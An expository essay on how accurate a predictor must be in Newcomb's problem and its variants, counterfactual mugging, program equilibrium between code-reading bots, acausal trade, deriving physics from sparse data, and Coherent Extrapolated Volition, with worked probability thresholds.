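Omega, the predictor in Newcomb's problem, is clearly possible if it needs only modest accuracy. One commenter in *Is Omega Impossible?* reported correctly predicting people's answers to problems like Newcomb's slightly more than half the time. Another was confident, based on Yudkowsky's writing, that Yudkowsky would take one box. Many objections to Omega apply only to a perfect or nearly perfect predictor.

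One of Nozick's correspondents, the physicist George Fredericks, objected that Omega couldn't know in advance about every light signal that would reach your eyes before you chose. The speed of light does rule out certainty, but an unforeseen signal would rarely change someone's choice when a million dollars is at stake. Nozick added that determinism wouldn't guarantee that a predictor like Omega could exist either, because the laws that determine your choice might not be computable.

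It would also be hard to know that you had met a real Omega. In some versions of the problem, Omega has been right in all of its last 100 games. A predictor that is 97% accurate would have about a 5% chance of such a record, and a conjuror who could slip money in or out of Box B after people had chosen would achieve it every time. *Is Omega Impossible?* favors taking one box for this reason.

Even a causal decision theorist should take one box if a trick is likely enough. Compared with taking both, taking one box gains $999,000 if there is a trick and loses $1,000 if there isn't, so it is better when the chance of a trick is more than one in a thousand. Many people who met Omega in real life would probably put the chance higher, so the philosophical dispute depends on assuming that nobody is cheating.

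A more technical objection uses the halting problem. Suppose the player is a program that runs another program, X, and takes Box B when X halts. To predict whether the player will ever take Box B, Omega must know whether X ever halts. An Omega that could predict every possible player would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

A time limit removes this objection. If players must choose within an hour or leave with nothing, Omega needs to know only what the player's program does in its first hour, and it can find out by running the program. On a computer ten times as fast as the player's, this takes six minutes. Omega also has to predict only the players it meets, who may be much simpler than the worst-case player.

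Unequal computing power can also prevent defiance, because a player can't act as a counterpredictive device if Omega's calculation has more steps than the player can complete in an hour. Even two equally powerful programs might predict each other by reasoning about each other's code instead of running it. For example, Omega could see that every path through the player's program ends with taking Box B.

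Some philosophers think the problem makes no sense even with a fallible predictor. Slezak (2005), in *Newcomb's Problem as Cognitive Illusion*, calls it a disguised game against yourself. To decide, you have to consider what Omega predicted, which depends on what you are about to decide. He quotes Richard Jeffrey's comparison with Escher's staircase, which seems to climb forever but returns to where it began. Maitzen and Wilson, in *Newcomb's Hidden Regress*, similarly argue that an unnoticed regress prevents anyone from setting up the problem.

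Circular reasoning of this kind doesn't always lead to a contradiction. Omega could correctly predict that you'll take one box or that you'll take both, and either case is consistent. Slezak objects that a predictor who examines your brain in advance has examined the wrong state, because only the state at the moment of decision counts. But he gives his own predictor an accuracy of 95%, and an earlier brain state could be enough to predict choices that accurately. His argument is more plausible for a predictor that can't be wrong.

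### Wolpert and Benford's two games

David Wolpert, who proved the theorems about inference devices, knew of a different way to dissolve the problem. Wolpert and Benford (2010), in *What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?*, argue that one-boxers and two-boxers are playing different games. Let y be your choice and g be Omega's guess. The probability of each combination can be split up in two ways:

P(y, g) = P(g | y) × P(y)

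P(y, g) = P(y | g) × P(g)

The one-boxer uses the first equation. Omega controls P(g | y), how its guess depends on your choice, and you control P(y), the probability of each choice. If Omega is accurate, you should take one box. The two-boxer uses the second equation. Omega controls P(g), the probability of each guess, and you control P(y | g), how your choice depends on the guess. You make P(y | g) the same for both guesses because you are free to ignore what Omega did. In this game you should take both boxes.

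The two games are incompatible. Suppose Omega is right 90% of the time about either choice, and you take one box half the time. You then take one box 90% of the time when Omega guesses "one box", but only 10% of the time when it guesses "two boxes". This violates the two-boxer's game, which requires your choice to be independent of Omega's guess. Wolpert and Benford prove that this conflict arises at any accuracy above 50%, unless you always make the same choice.

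They conclude that Omega's accuracy is irrelevant. This is true of the conflict between the games, but accuracy still matters within the one-boxer's game, where the 50.05% threshold applies. In the two-boxer's game, p₁ + p₂ is always 1, so it never reaches the 1.001 needed to make one-boxing worthwhile.

The order of events does not affect the mathematics, so Wolpert and Benford also consider an Omega that makes its "prediction" after you have chosen. In this version, the one-boxer assumes that Omega can observe the choice, and the two-boxer assumes that the choice can be completely hidden from Omega. These assumptions are clearly incompatible. Wolpert and Benford argue that Newcomb's problem has a definite answer once someone specifies which game is being played.

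This is a good criticism of anyone who says both that Omega is accurate and that their choice has no connection with its guess. But a causal decision theorist doesn't need to deny the connection. She can accept that Omega is right about 99% of people like her, and that her choice is therefore strong evidence of what is in Box B, and still take both boxes because her choice doesn't cause the contents. Wolpert and Benford deliberately leave causality out of their argument because it is controversial. The argument therefore doesn't settle which side is right, because the two sides disagree about causality.

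### Transparent boxes

In a version by Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, so you can see Omega's prediction before you choose. You can then contradict the prediction, as the box with two lights does, by taking both boxes if Box B is full and only Box B if it is empty.

The contradiction comes from asking Omega to predict your actual choice. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a different rule. Omega fills Box B if it predicts that you would take only Box B upon seeing that both boxes were full. The table compares the two rules for an Omega that makes no mistakes:

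| What you would do | Correct predictions of your actual choice | Box B under the conditional rule | Your payoff under the conditional rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take only Box B | One box | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Always take both | Two boxes | Empty | $1,000 |
| Take only Box B if it is full, both if it is empty | Either | Full | $1,000,000 |
| Take both if Box B is full, only Box B if it is empty | None | Empty | $0 |

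Under the first rule, the third player has two fixed points and the fourth has none. Under the conditional rule, each has exactly one outcome. Omega correctly predicts that the fourth player would take both boxes if Box B were full, so it leaves Box B empty. The player then takes only Box B, but Omega made no prediction about what the player would do if Box B were empty.

A drawback of the conditional rule is that nobody can check every prediction. People who see an empty Box B may insist that they would have left the $1,000 behind if the box had been full, and nobody can prove them wrong from Omega's record.

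Seeing the money also changes what the theories recommend. Causal and evidential decision theorists who see that Box B is full take both boxes, because $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000 and their choice gives them no new evidence about what is inside. An accurate Omega foresees this, so they usually find Box B empty. An evidential decision theorist would pay for a blindfold, since she would take only Box B if she couldn't see inside.

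Functional decision theorists leave the $1,000 even when they can see the million in Box B. They compare the average winnings of people who would do this with those of people who wouldn't. If Omega is 99% accurate, and both groups take both boxes when Box B is empty, the averages are $990,010 and $11,000, respectively. People who would leave the $1,000 average more as long as Omega's accuracy is above about 50.03%, so this version doesn't need a perfect predictor either.

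Many people find this hard to accept, because the player can see that taking Box A would cost nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that it feels strange, but reply that people who would take Box A rarely see a full box. The disagreement is about whether to judge a choice by its results in the situation you are in, or by the results of being someone who would make that choice.

### Counterfactual mugging

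Counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov posed on LessWrong in 2009, sharpens this disagreement because paying can no longer gain you anything. Omega flips a fair coin, tells you it landed tails, and asks you for $100. It explains that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if it had predicted that you would pay after tails.

Before the flip, you would want to be someone who pays. If Omega always predicts correctly, people who would pay gain an average of $4,950 (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), and people who would refuse gain nothing. If it predicts correctly with probability p, the averages are:

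Would pay: ½ × p × $10,000 − ½ × $100

Would refuse: ½ × (1 − p) × $10,000

Paying is better when p is above 50.5%. This threshold is about ten times as far above 50% as the one in Newcomb's problem because the prize is only a hundred times the cost.

Omega has to predict what you would do after tails even when the coin lands heads. It never asks you for the money in that case, so nobody can compare its prediction with what you do. Evidence of its accuracy would have to come from elsewhere, such as an understanding of its method or its record on similar predictions that people could check.

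After tails, causal and evidential decision theorists refuse to pay, because the coin has already landed and $100 can't get them anything that depended on heads. Someone who follows the policy that looked best before the flip pays anyway. A defender of paying can say that you would have signed a contract to do so if anyone had offered you one in advance. Opponents reply that nobody did, and that a rational person should use the information she now has. A more accurate predictor wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both sides can agree that Omega is never wrong.

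### Agents that can simulate their predictor

The usual reply to the halting objection gives Omega more computing power than the player. A problem known on LessWrong as "agent simulates predictor" reverses this. Omega can calculate for only a second, while the player has an hour and a copy of Omega's program. The boxes are opaque, but the player can work out what is in Box B by running that program.

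Suppose the player does so and finds that Omega predicted one box. The million is then in Box B, and the player is tempted to take both boxes. But a player who would always do so is easy to predict. Omega doesn't have to run the player's whole program to notice an instruction to find out Omega's prediction and then take both boxes. It therefore predicts two boxes, and the player finds out that Box B is empty.

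A simpler player who reliably took one box and couldn't run Omega's program would leave with a million dollars, so in this problem the ability to predict Omega makes a player poorer.

The assumption is that Omega, though much weaker than the player, can predict its choice accurately by reasoning about how the player makes decisions. This is plausible if the player runs a short, clear program, less plausible if its choice depends on an hour of complicated calculation, and impossible if it works out Omega's prediction and always does the opposite.

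One solution is for Omega to fill Box B only if it can prove, within its second of calculation, that the player will take one box. A defiant player then causes no contradiction, because an empty box means only that Omega didn't find a proof. The rule also gives players a reason to be easy to understand, since a player who intends to take one box will still find Box B empty if its program is too complicated for Omega to analyse in a second.

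## Other thought experiments that assume great predictive power

Newcomb's problem requires only a predictor slightly more accurate than a coin flip. Other thought experiments involve a machine that infers the laws of physics from almost no data, agents that predict each other without communicating, or a machine that works out what people would want if they were wiser. In each case, further gains in predictive accuracy eventually stop helping, though for different reasons.

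### General relativity from a falling apple

Yudkowsky's 2008 short story *That Alien Message* takes place in a world where the average IQ is 140 and people as smart as Einstein are common. One night, stars start to brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit per second to Earth. After a month and a half, people have received about 4.2 million bits, which turn out to be a picture of another universe. More pictures follow at ten-year intervals, and physicists gradually work out that universe's laws.

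Yudkowsky's moral is that even Einstein used the evidence he had very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third frame, though it would be "perhaps not the dominant hypothesis" compared with Newton's theory. The theoretical limit on how efficiently evidence can be used is Solomonoff's predictor, which weighs every computable hypothesis. Yudkowsky would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no superintelligence will come close to that limit.

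On average, one bit of evidence can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so a hypothesis that starts with a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ needs about 1,000 bits of evidence to become likely. A small colour frame of 640 by 480 pixels has more than enough bits, at 7.4 million before compression, but most of them repeat one another or have nothing to do with gravity. The blogger titotal, a computational physicist who wrote a reply to Yudkowsky in 2023, compares this to taking a photograph in a dark room with the lens cap on, when a 400-megapixel camera would record hardly more than a Game Boy camera.

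titotal's main objection is that the frames fit many theories. The camera could be on an accelerating spaceship, the ground could exert a constant force on everything, or the apple could be part of a simulation that follows whatever rule its programmer chose. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object about 10²⁵ times as heavy as anything in view. Two apples falling side by side would even seem to count against Newton, because they don't visibly attract each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each one about a nanometre in ten seconds, and a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder.

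Choosing between Newton and Einstein would be even harder. Near the Earth's surface, general relativity changes Newton's predictions by about one part in a billion. An apple falls about 2 cm in three frames of ordinary video, so the two theories' predictions of its position differ by less than the width of an atom. Astronomers found the difference in Mercury's orbit, which rotates 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts, and in starlight, which bends by 1.75 arcseconds when it passes close to the Sun.

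If two hypotheses give the same probability to every video frame, no number of frames will change the odds between them. Suppose general relativity takes 100 more bits to write as a program than Newton's theory. Solomonoff's predictor would start with odds of 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 against general relativity, and a full day of video of falling apples would leave those odds practically unchanged.

Whether Yudkowsky is right therefore depends on what "having a hypothesis" means. Solomonoff's predictor has general relativity on its list before it sees any frames, because the list includes every computable hypothesis. titotal acknowledges this reading but doesn't find it interesting, since a monkey at a typewriter could also produce Newton's equations without deducing them. If Yudkowsky means that the machine would have good reason to believe general relativity, he is wrong however intelligent the machine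 is, because the frames don't contain the evidence.

Yudkowsky probably meant something in between, that the theory would rank high enough to be worth testing. Einstein's own work gives this some support. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) argues that Einstein had too little data to reach general relativity by generalising from observations. One of his starting points was that a person in a closed lift can't distinguish gravity from acceleration, which is also why titotal's spaceship is hard to rule out. But unlike the machine, which has only an apple to observe, Einstein could build on centuries of physics, including his own special relativity.

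In Yudkowsky's story, too, people confirm a theory long after they first think of it. Two rival theories remain possible after the first picture. The second picture rules out one of them, and after the third, physicists have to substantially revise the equations they had favoured.

A less powerful reasoner can't list every hypothesis, so it also has to find the right one. In February 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis suggested training a model only on what people knew by 1911 and seeing whether it discovers general relativity. Zhang's *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes early attempts at this kind of test. A model trained on text from before 1900 mostly failed to produce modern physics, even with hints. Given a description of the photoelectric effect, it once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta.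 Another model, supposedly limited to knowledge from before 1930, could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s, so later information had leaked into its training data.

A model can also predict well without finding the underlying law. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the kind of neural network used in language models, on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' paths accurately, even in solar systems it hadn't seen. The researchers then gave it a few examples of the gravitational forces on the planets and had it predict the rest. Its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed from one set of solar systems to another.

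*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that transformers can learn Newton's version if their designers build in a few simple assumptions, such as that nearby positions should have similar representations. These assumptions contain very little physics. That supports Yudkowsky's view that a good starting point can let a learner infer much more from the same evidence, but these models still learned from many orbits.

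None of these experiments used a leading AI system, so they don't show what the best models could do. Zahavy seems to go too far in arguing that language models are structurally incapable of forming new premises like Einstein's. Zhang notes that in May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Sendhil Mullainathan, who co-wrote the study of orbits, considers the disproof a real conceptual advance, although it combined ideas already in the literature.

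### Programs that read each other's code

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Typical payoffs are:

| Your choice | The other player cooperates | The other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | You get 2, they get 2 | You get 0, they get 3 |
| Defect | You get 3, they get 0 | You get 1, they get 1 |

Defecting always earns you one point more, so if the game is played only once, two players who reason this way get 1 each instead of 2.

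Suppose each player instead submits a program to play the game, and each program can read the other's code. One solution is a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself, which Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Two CliqueBots get 2 each, and a player who switched to a different program would get at most 1. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by submitting a different program. But *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that this kind of cooperation is very fragile. Adding a comment to one copy's code would end it, even though comments don't affect what a program does.

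Running the opponent to see what it does isn't a practical alternative, since two programs that did this to each other would need a reflective oracle. Barasz and colleagues use proofs instead. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. It isn't obvious what two FairBots will do, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem consistent. The answer comes from Löb's theorem, which applies to formal systems that include basic arithmetic. If such a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. The argument goes as follows:

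1. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If P is provable, each FairBot will find a proof that the other cooperates, so both will cooperate and P will be true.
3. The formal system can prove step 2 from the code of the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove P. Both FairBots find a proof and cooperate.

The two programs don't have to be identical, or even written in the same programming language. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided that the formal system proves only true statements. No program can therefore get 3 points from FairBot, so two FairBots are in equilibrium, as *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) also explains.

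FairBot cooperates with programs that always cooperate, so it gets 2 points when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against programs that always cooperate.

PrudentBot's extra proof needs an extra axiom, that arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against a constant defector because it can't find a proof that the defector will cooperate. To predict this, PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system could prove anything, including that the defector will cooperate, and Gödel showed that arithmetic can't prove its own consistency.

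FairBot needs its opponent's complete code and enough time to search for a proof that the opponent will cooperate, but it doesn't have to predict every opponent. If it can't find a proof, it defects. A version that checks only proofs up to a certain length still cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough. If the limit is too low, two such programs get 1 point each, the same as if they hadn't read each other's code. Cooperation is therefore still possible with much less predictive power, although the searches are very inefficient and people have no source code to share.

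It doesn't require an unusual decision theory either. The other program reads the code you submit, so your choice of program affects what it does. If you expect the other player to submit FairBot, even a causal decision theorist would recommend submitting it too.

### Trade between agents that never communicate

Acausal trade extends this idea to agents that can't exchange code. LessWrong's *Acausal trade* defines it as two agents benefiting because each predicts what the other wants and does it, even if they can't communicate or affect each other. They could be so far apart that light will never travel between them, and each may lack direct evidence that the other exists.

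An example on LessWrong involves one agent that values time and another that values space. If the first is in a universe with plenty of space but little time, it can do little for its own goal but a lot for the other agent's. The second may be in the opposite situation. Before knowing which kind of universe they will be in, both would do better if each agreed to help the other in such cases.

Each agent helps because it expects the other to predict its choice. Take the prisoner's dilemma again, and suppose your partner cooperates if it predicts that you will cooperate, and otherwise defects. If its prediction is correct with probability p, whichever choice you make, your expected payoffs are:

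Cooperate: p × 2 + (1 − p) × 0 = 2p

Defect: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3 = 3 − 2p

Cooperation has a higher expected score than defection when p is above 75%. This threshold is much higher than the 50.05% needed in Newcomb's problem, because mutual cooperation is worth only one point more than mutual defection.

The threshold is lower when agents can do each other large favours at little cost. Let c be the cost of your favour, b the value of the favour you hope to receive, and q the chance that a suitable partner exists. If you do the favour, you pay c and receive b with probability qp. If you don't, you receive b with probability q(1 − p). The favour is therefore worth doing when:

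q × (2p − 1) × b > c

| Value of the favour compared with its cost | Accuracy needed if the partner certainly exists | Accuracy needed if there is a 10% chance that the partner exists |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 75% | Never worthwhile |
| 10 times | 55% | Never worthwhile |
| 20 times | 52.5% | 75% |
| 100 times | 50.5% | 55% |

If an acausal trading partner has a 10% chance of existing, and each favour is worth ten times as much to the recipient as what the giver gives up, the trade only breaks even if the partner predicts perfectly. Acausal trade can be worthwhile even if prediction is only modestly accurate, but better prediction can't make up for a partner who is too unlikely to exist.

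As with Omega, the accuracy has to come from knowledge about you, not from a guess that would be right for most agents. It is hard to see how a partner that has never observed you could have much of it. LessWrong suggests that a superintelligence could infer that other superintelligences probably exist, since intelligence is useful for almost any goal, and then estimate what they want. It also notes that when goals are complicated, an agent might not be able to conclude that any particular partner has a meaningful chance of existing and trading.

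All these calculations treat your partner's prediction as depending on your choice, even though you can't affect your partner. LessWrong bases acausal trade on functional decision theory or the closely related updateless decision theory. An agent using updateless decision theory follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Evidential decision theory gives the same thresholds here. A causal decision theorist defects no matter how accurate the partner's predictions are.

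A common objection is that an agent could back out after its partner has committed. The reply is that a partner that predicts well enough would have expected this and never committed. As in Newcomb's problem, a causal decision theorist who is about to choose won't find this reply persuasive.

### Predicting what people would want

Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so it seems clear that he would want box B if he knew more. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes extending this reasoning to all of humanity. A superintelligent machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were and had spent longer growing up together. It would then act on the wishes they shared.

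This is harder than the example with the boxes suggests. Yudkowsky also imagines that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code Fred would want an AI to run. Fred would need years of education to answer, and different possible future Freds would probably write different programs.

Yudkowsky describes three ways such predictions can become unreliable. The first is spread, when a person's future wishes are random or impossible to calculate, such as a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. The second is muddle, when wishes conflict. Someone might not want a banana if they got one but complain if they didn't, so they have no stable answer, like the contrarian invited to a party. The third is distance, which is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the person today.

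Yudkowsky accepts that nobody could simulate people perfectly, however much computing power they had, and that quantum randomness may mean there is no single fact to predict, even in principle. In that case, the best possible predictor would give each outcome a probability, as it would for a biased coin.

A deeper problem is that the question is incomplete until someone chooses how to extrapolate. Suppose Maya would come to oppose eating meat if she spent a year caring for animals and then a year working on a farm, but not if she did them in the opposite order. Perfect predictions of both results still wouldn't determine what Maya would want "if she knew more". One adviser might send her to study biology and another to a monastery, each sincerely believing that this would make her wiser, and more predictive power wouldn't show which of them was right.

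Yudkowsky responds that the machine should act only where the extrapolations agree. Where they don't, it should leave people's options open, and if the whole result is too chaotic, it should shut down safely rather than guess. He would let designers try a few reasonable ways to extrapolate, with a human "Last Judge" to check the outcome. If none produced agreement, the right conclusion might be that humanity doesn't want anything coherent.

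This greatly reduces the accuracy required. The machine would be looking for broad agreement, and groups can be easier to predict than individuals. In Yudkowsky's example, a machine might be 99% confident that between 78% and 82% of people would support a proposal. Suppose each of a million people independently has an 80% chance of supporting it. A prediction that a particular person will support it is wrong one time in five, but the share who support it will almost certainly be between 79.8% and 80.2%.

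The calculation works only if the errors are independent. If the machine's model of how education changes people is wrong, its predictions will all be wrong in the same direction, and including more people won't help. Yudkowsky points out that a very detailed simulation of a person might itself be conscious, so the machine might have to use cruder models for ethical reasons, which could cause such a bias.

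The method can also produce the agreement. If the machine imagined everyone reading the same ten books, they might all reach the same conclusions, but different books could have led them all to other conclusions. A more cautious machine would act only on wishes that appeared under every reasonable method. These might include preventing human extinction, but probably not settling whether chimpanzees should be citizens. That fits Yudkowsky's guess that people would want the machine to provide emergency first aid rather than make all their decisions.

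He also requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. An 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand, may not justify filling the world with cheesecake, but it probably justifies stopping people from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

The machine's actions would help shape the future it was trying to predict, and Yudkowsky had not yet worked out how to prevent an infinite recursion. As with the newspaper that predicts a bank run, more than one prediction might be self-fulfilling.
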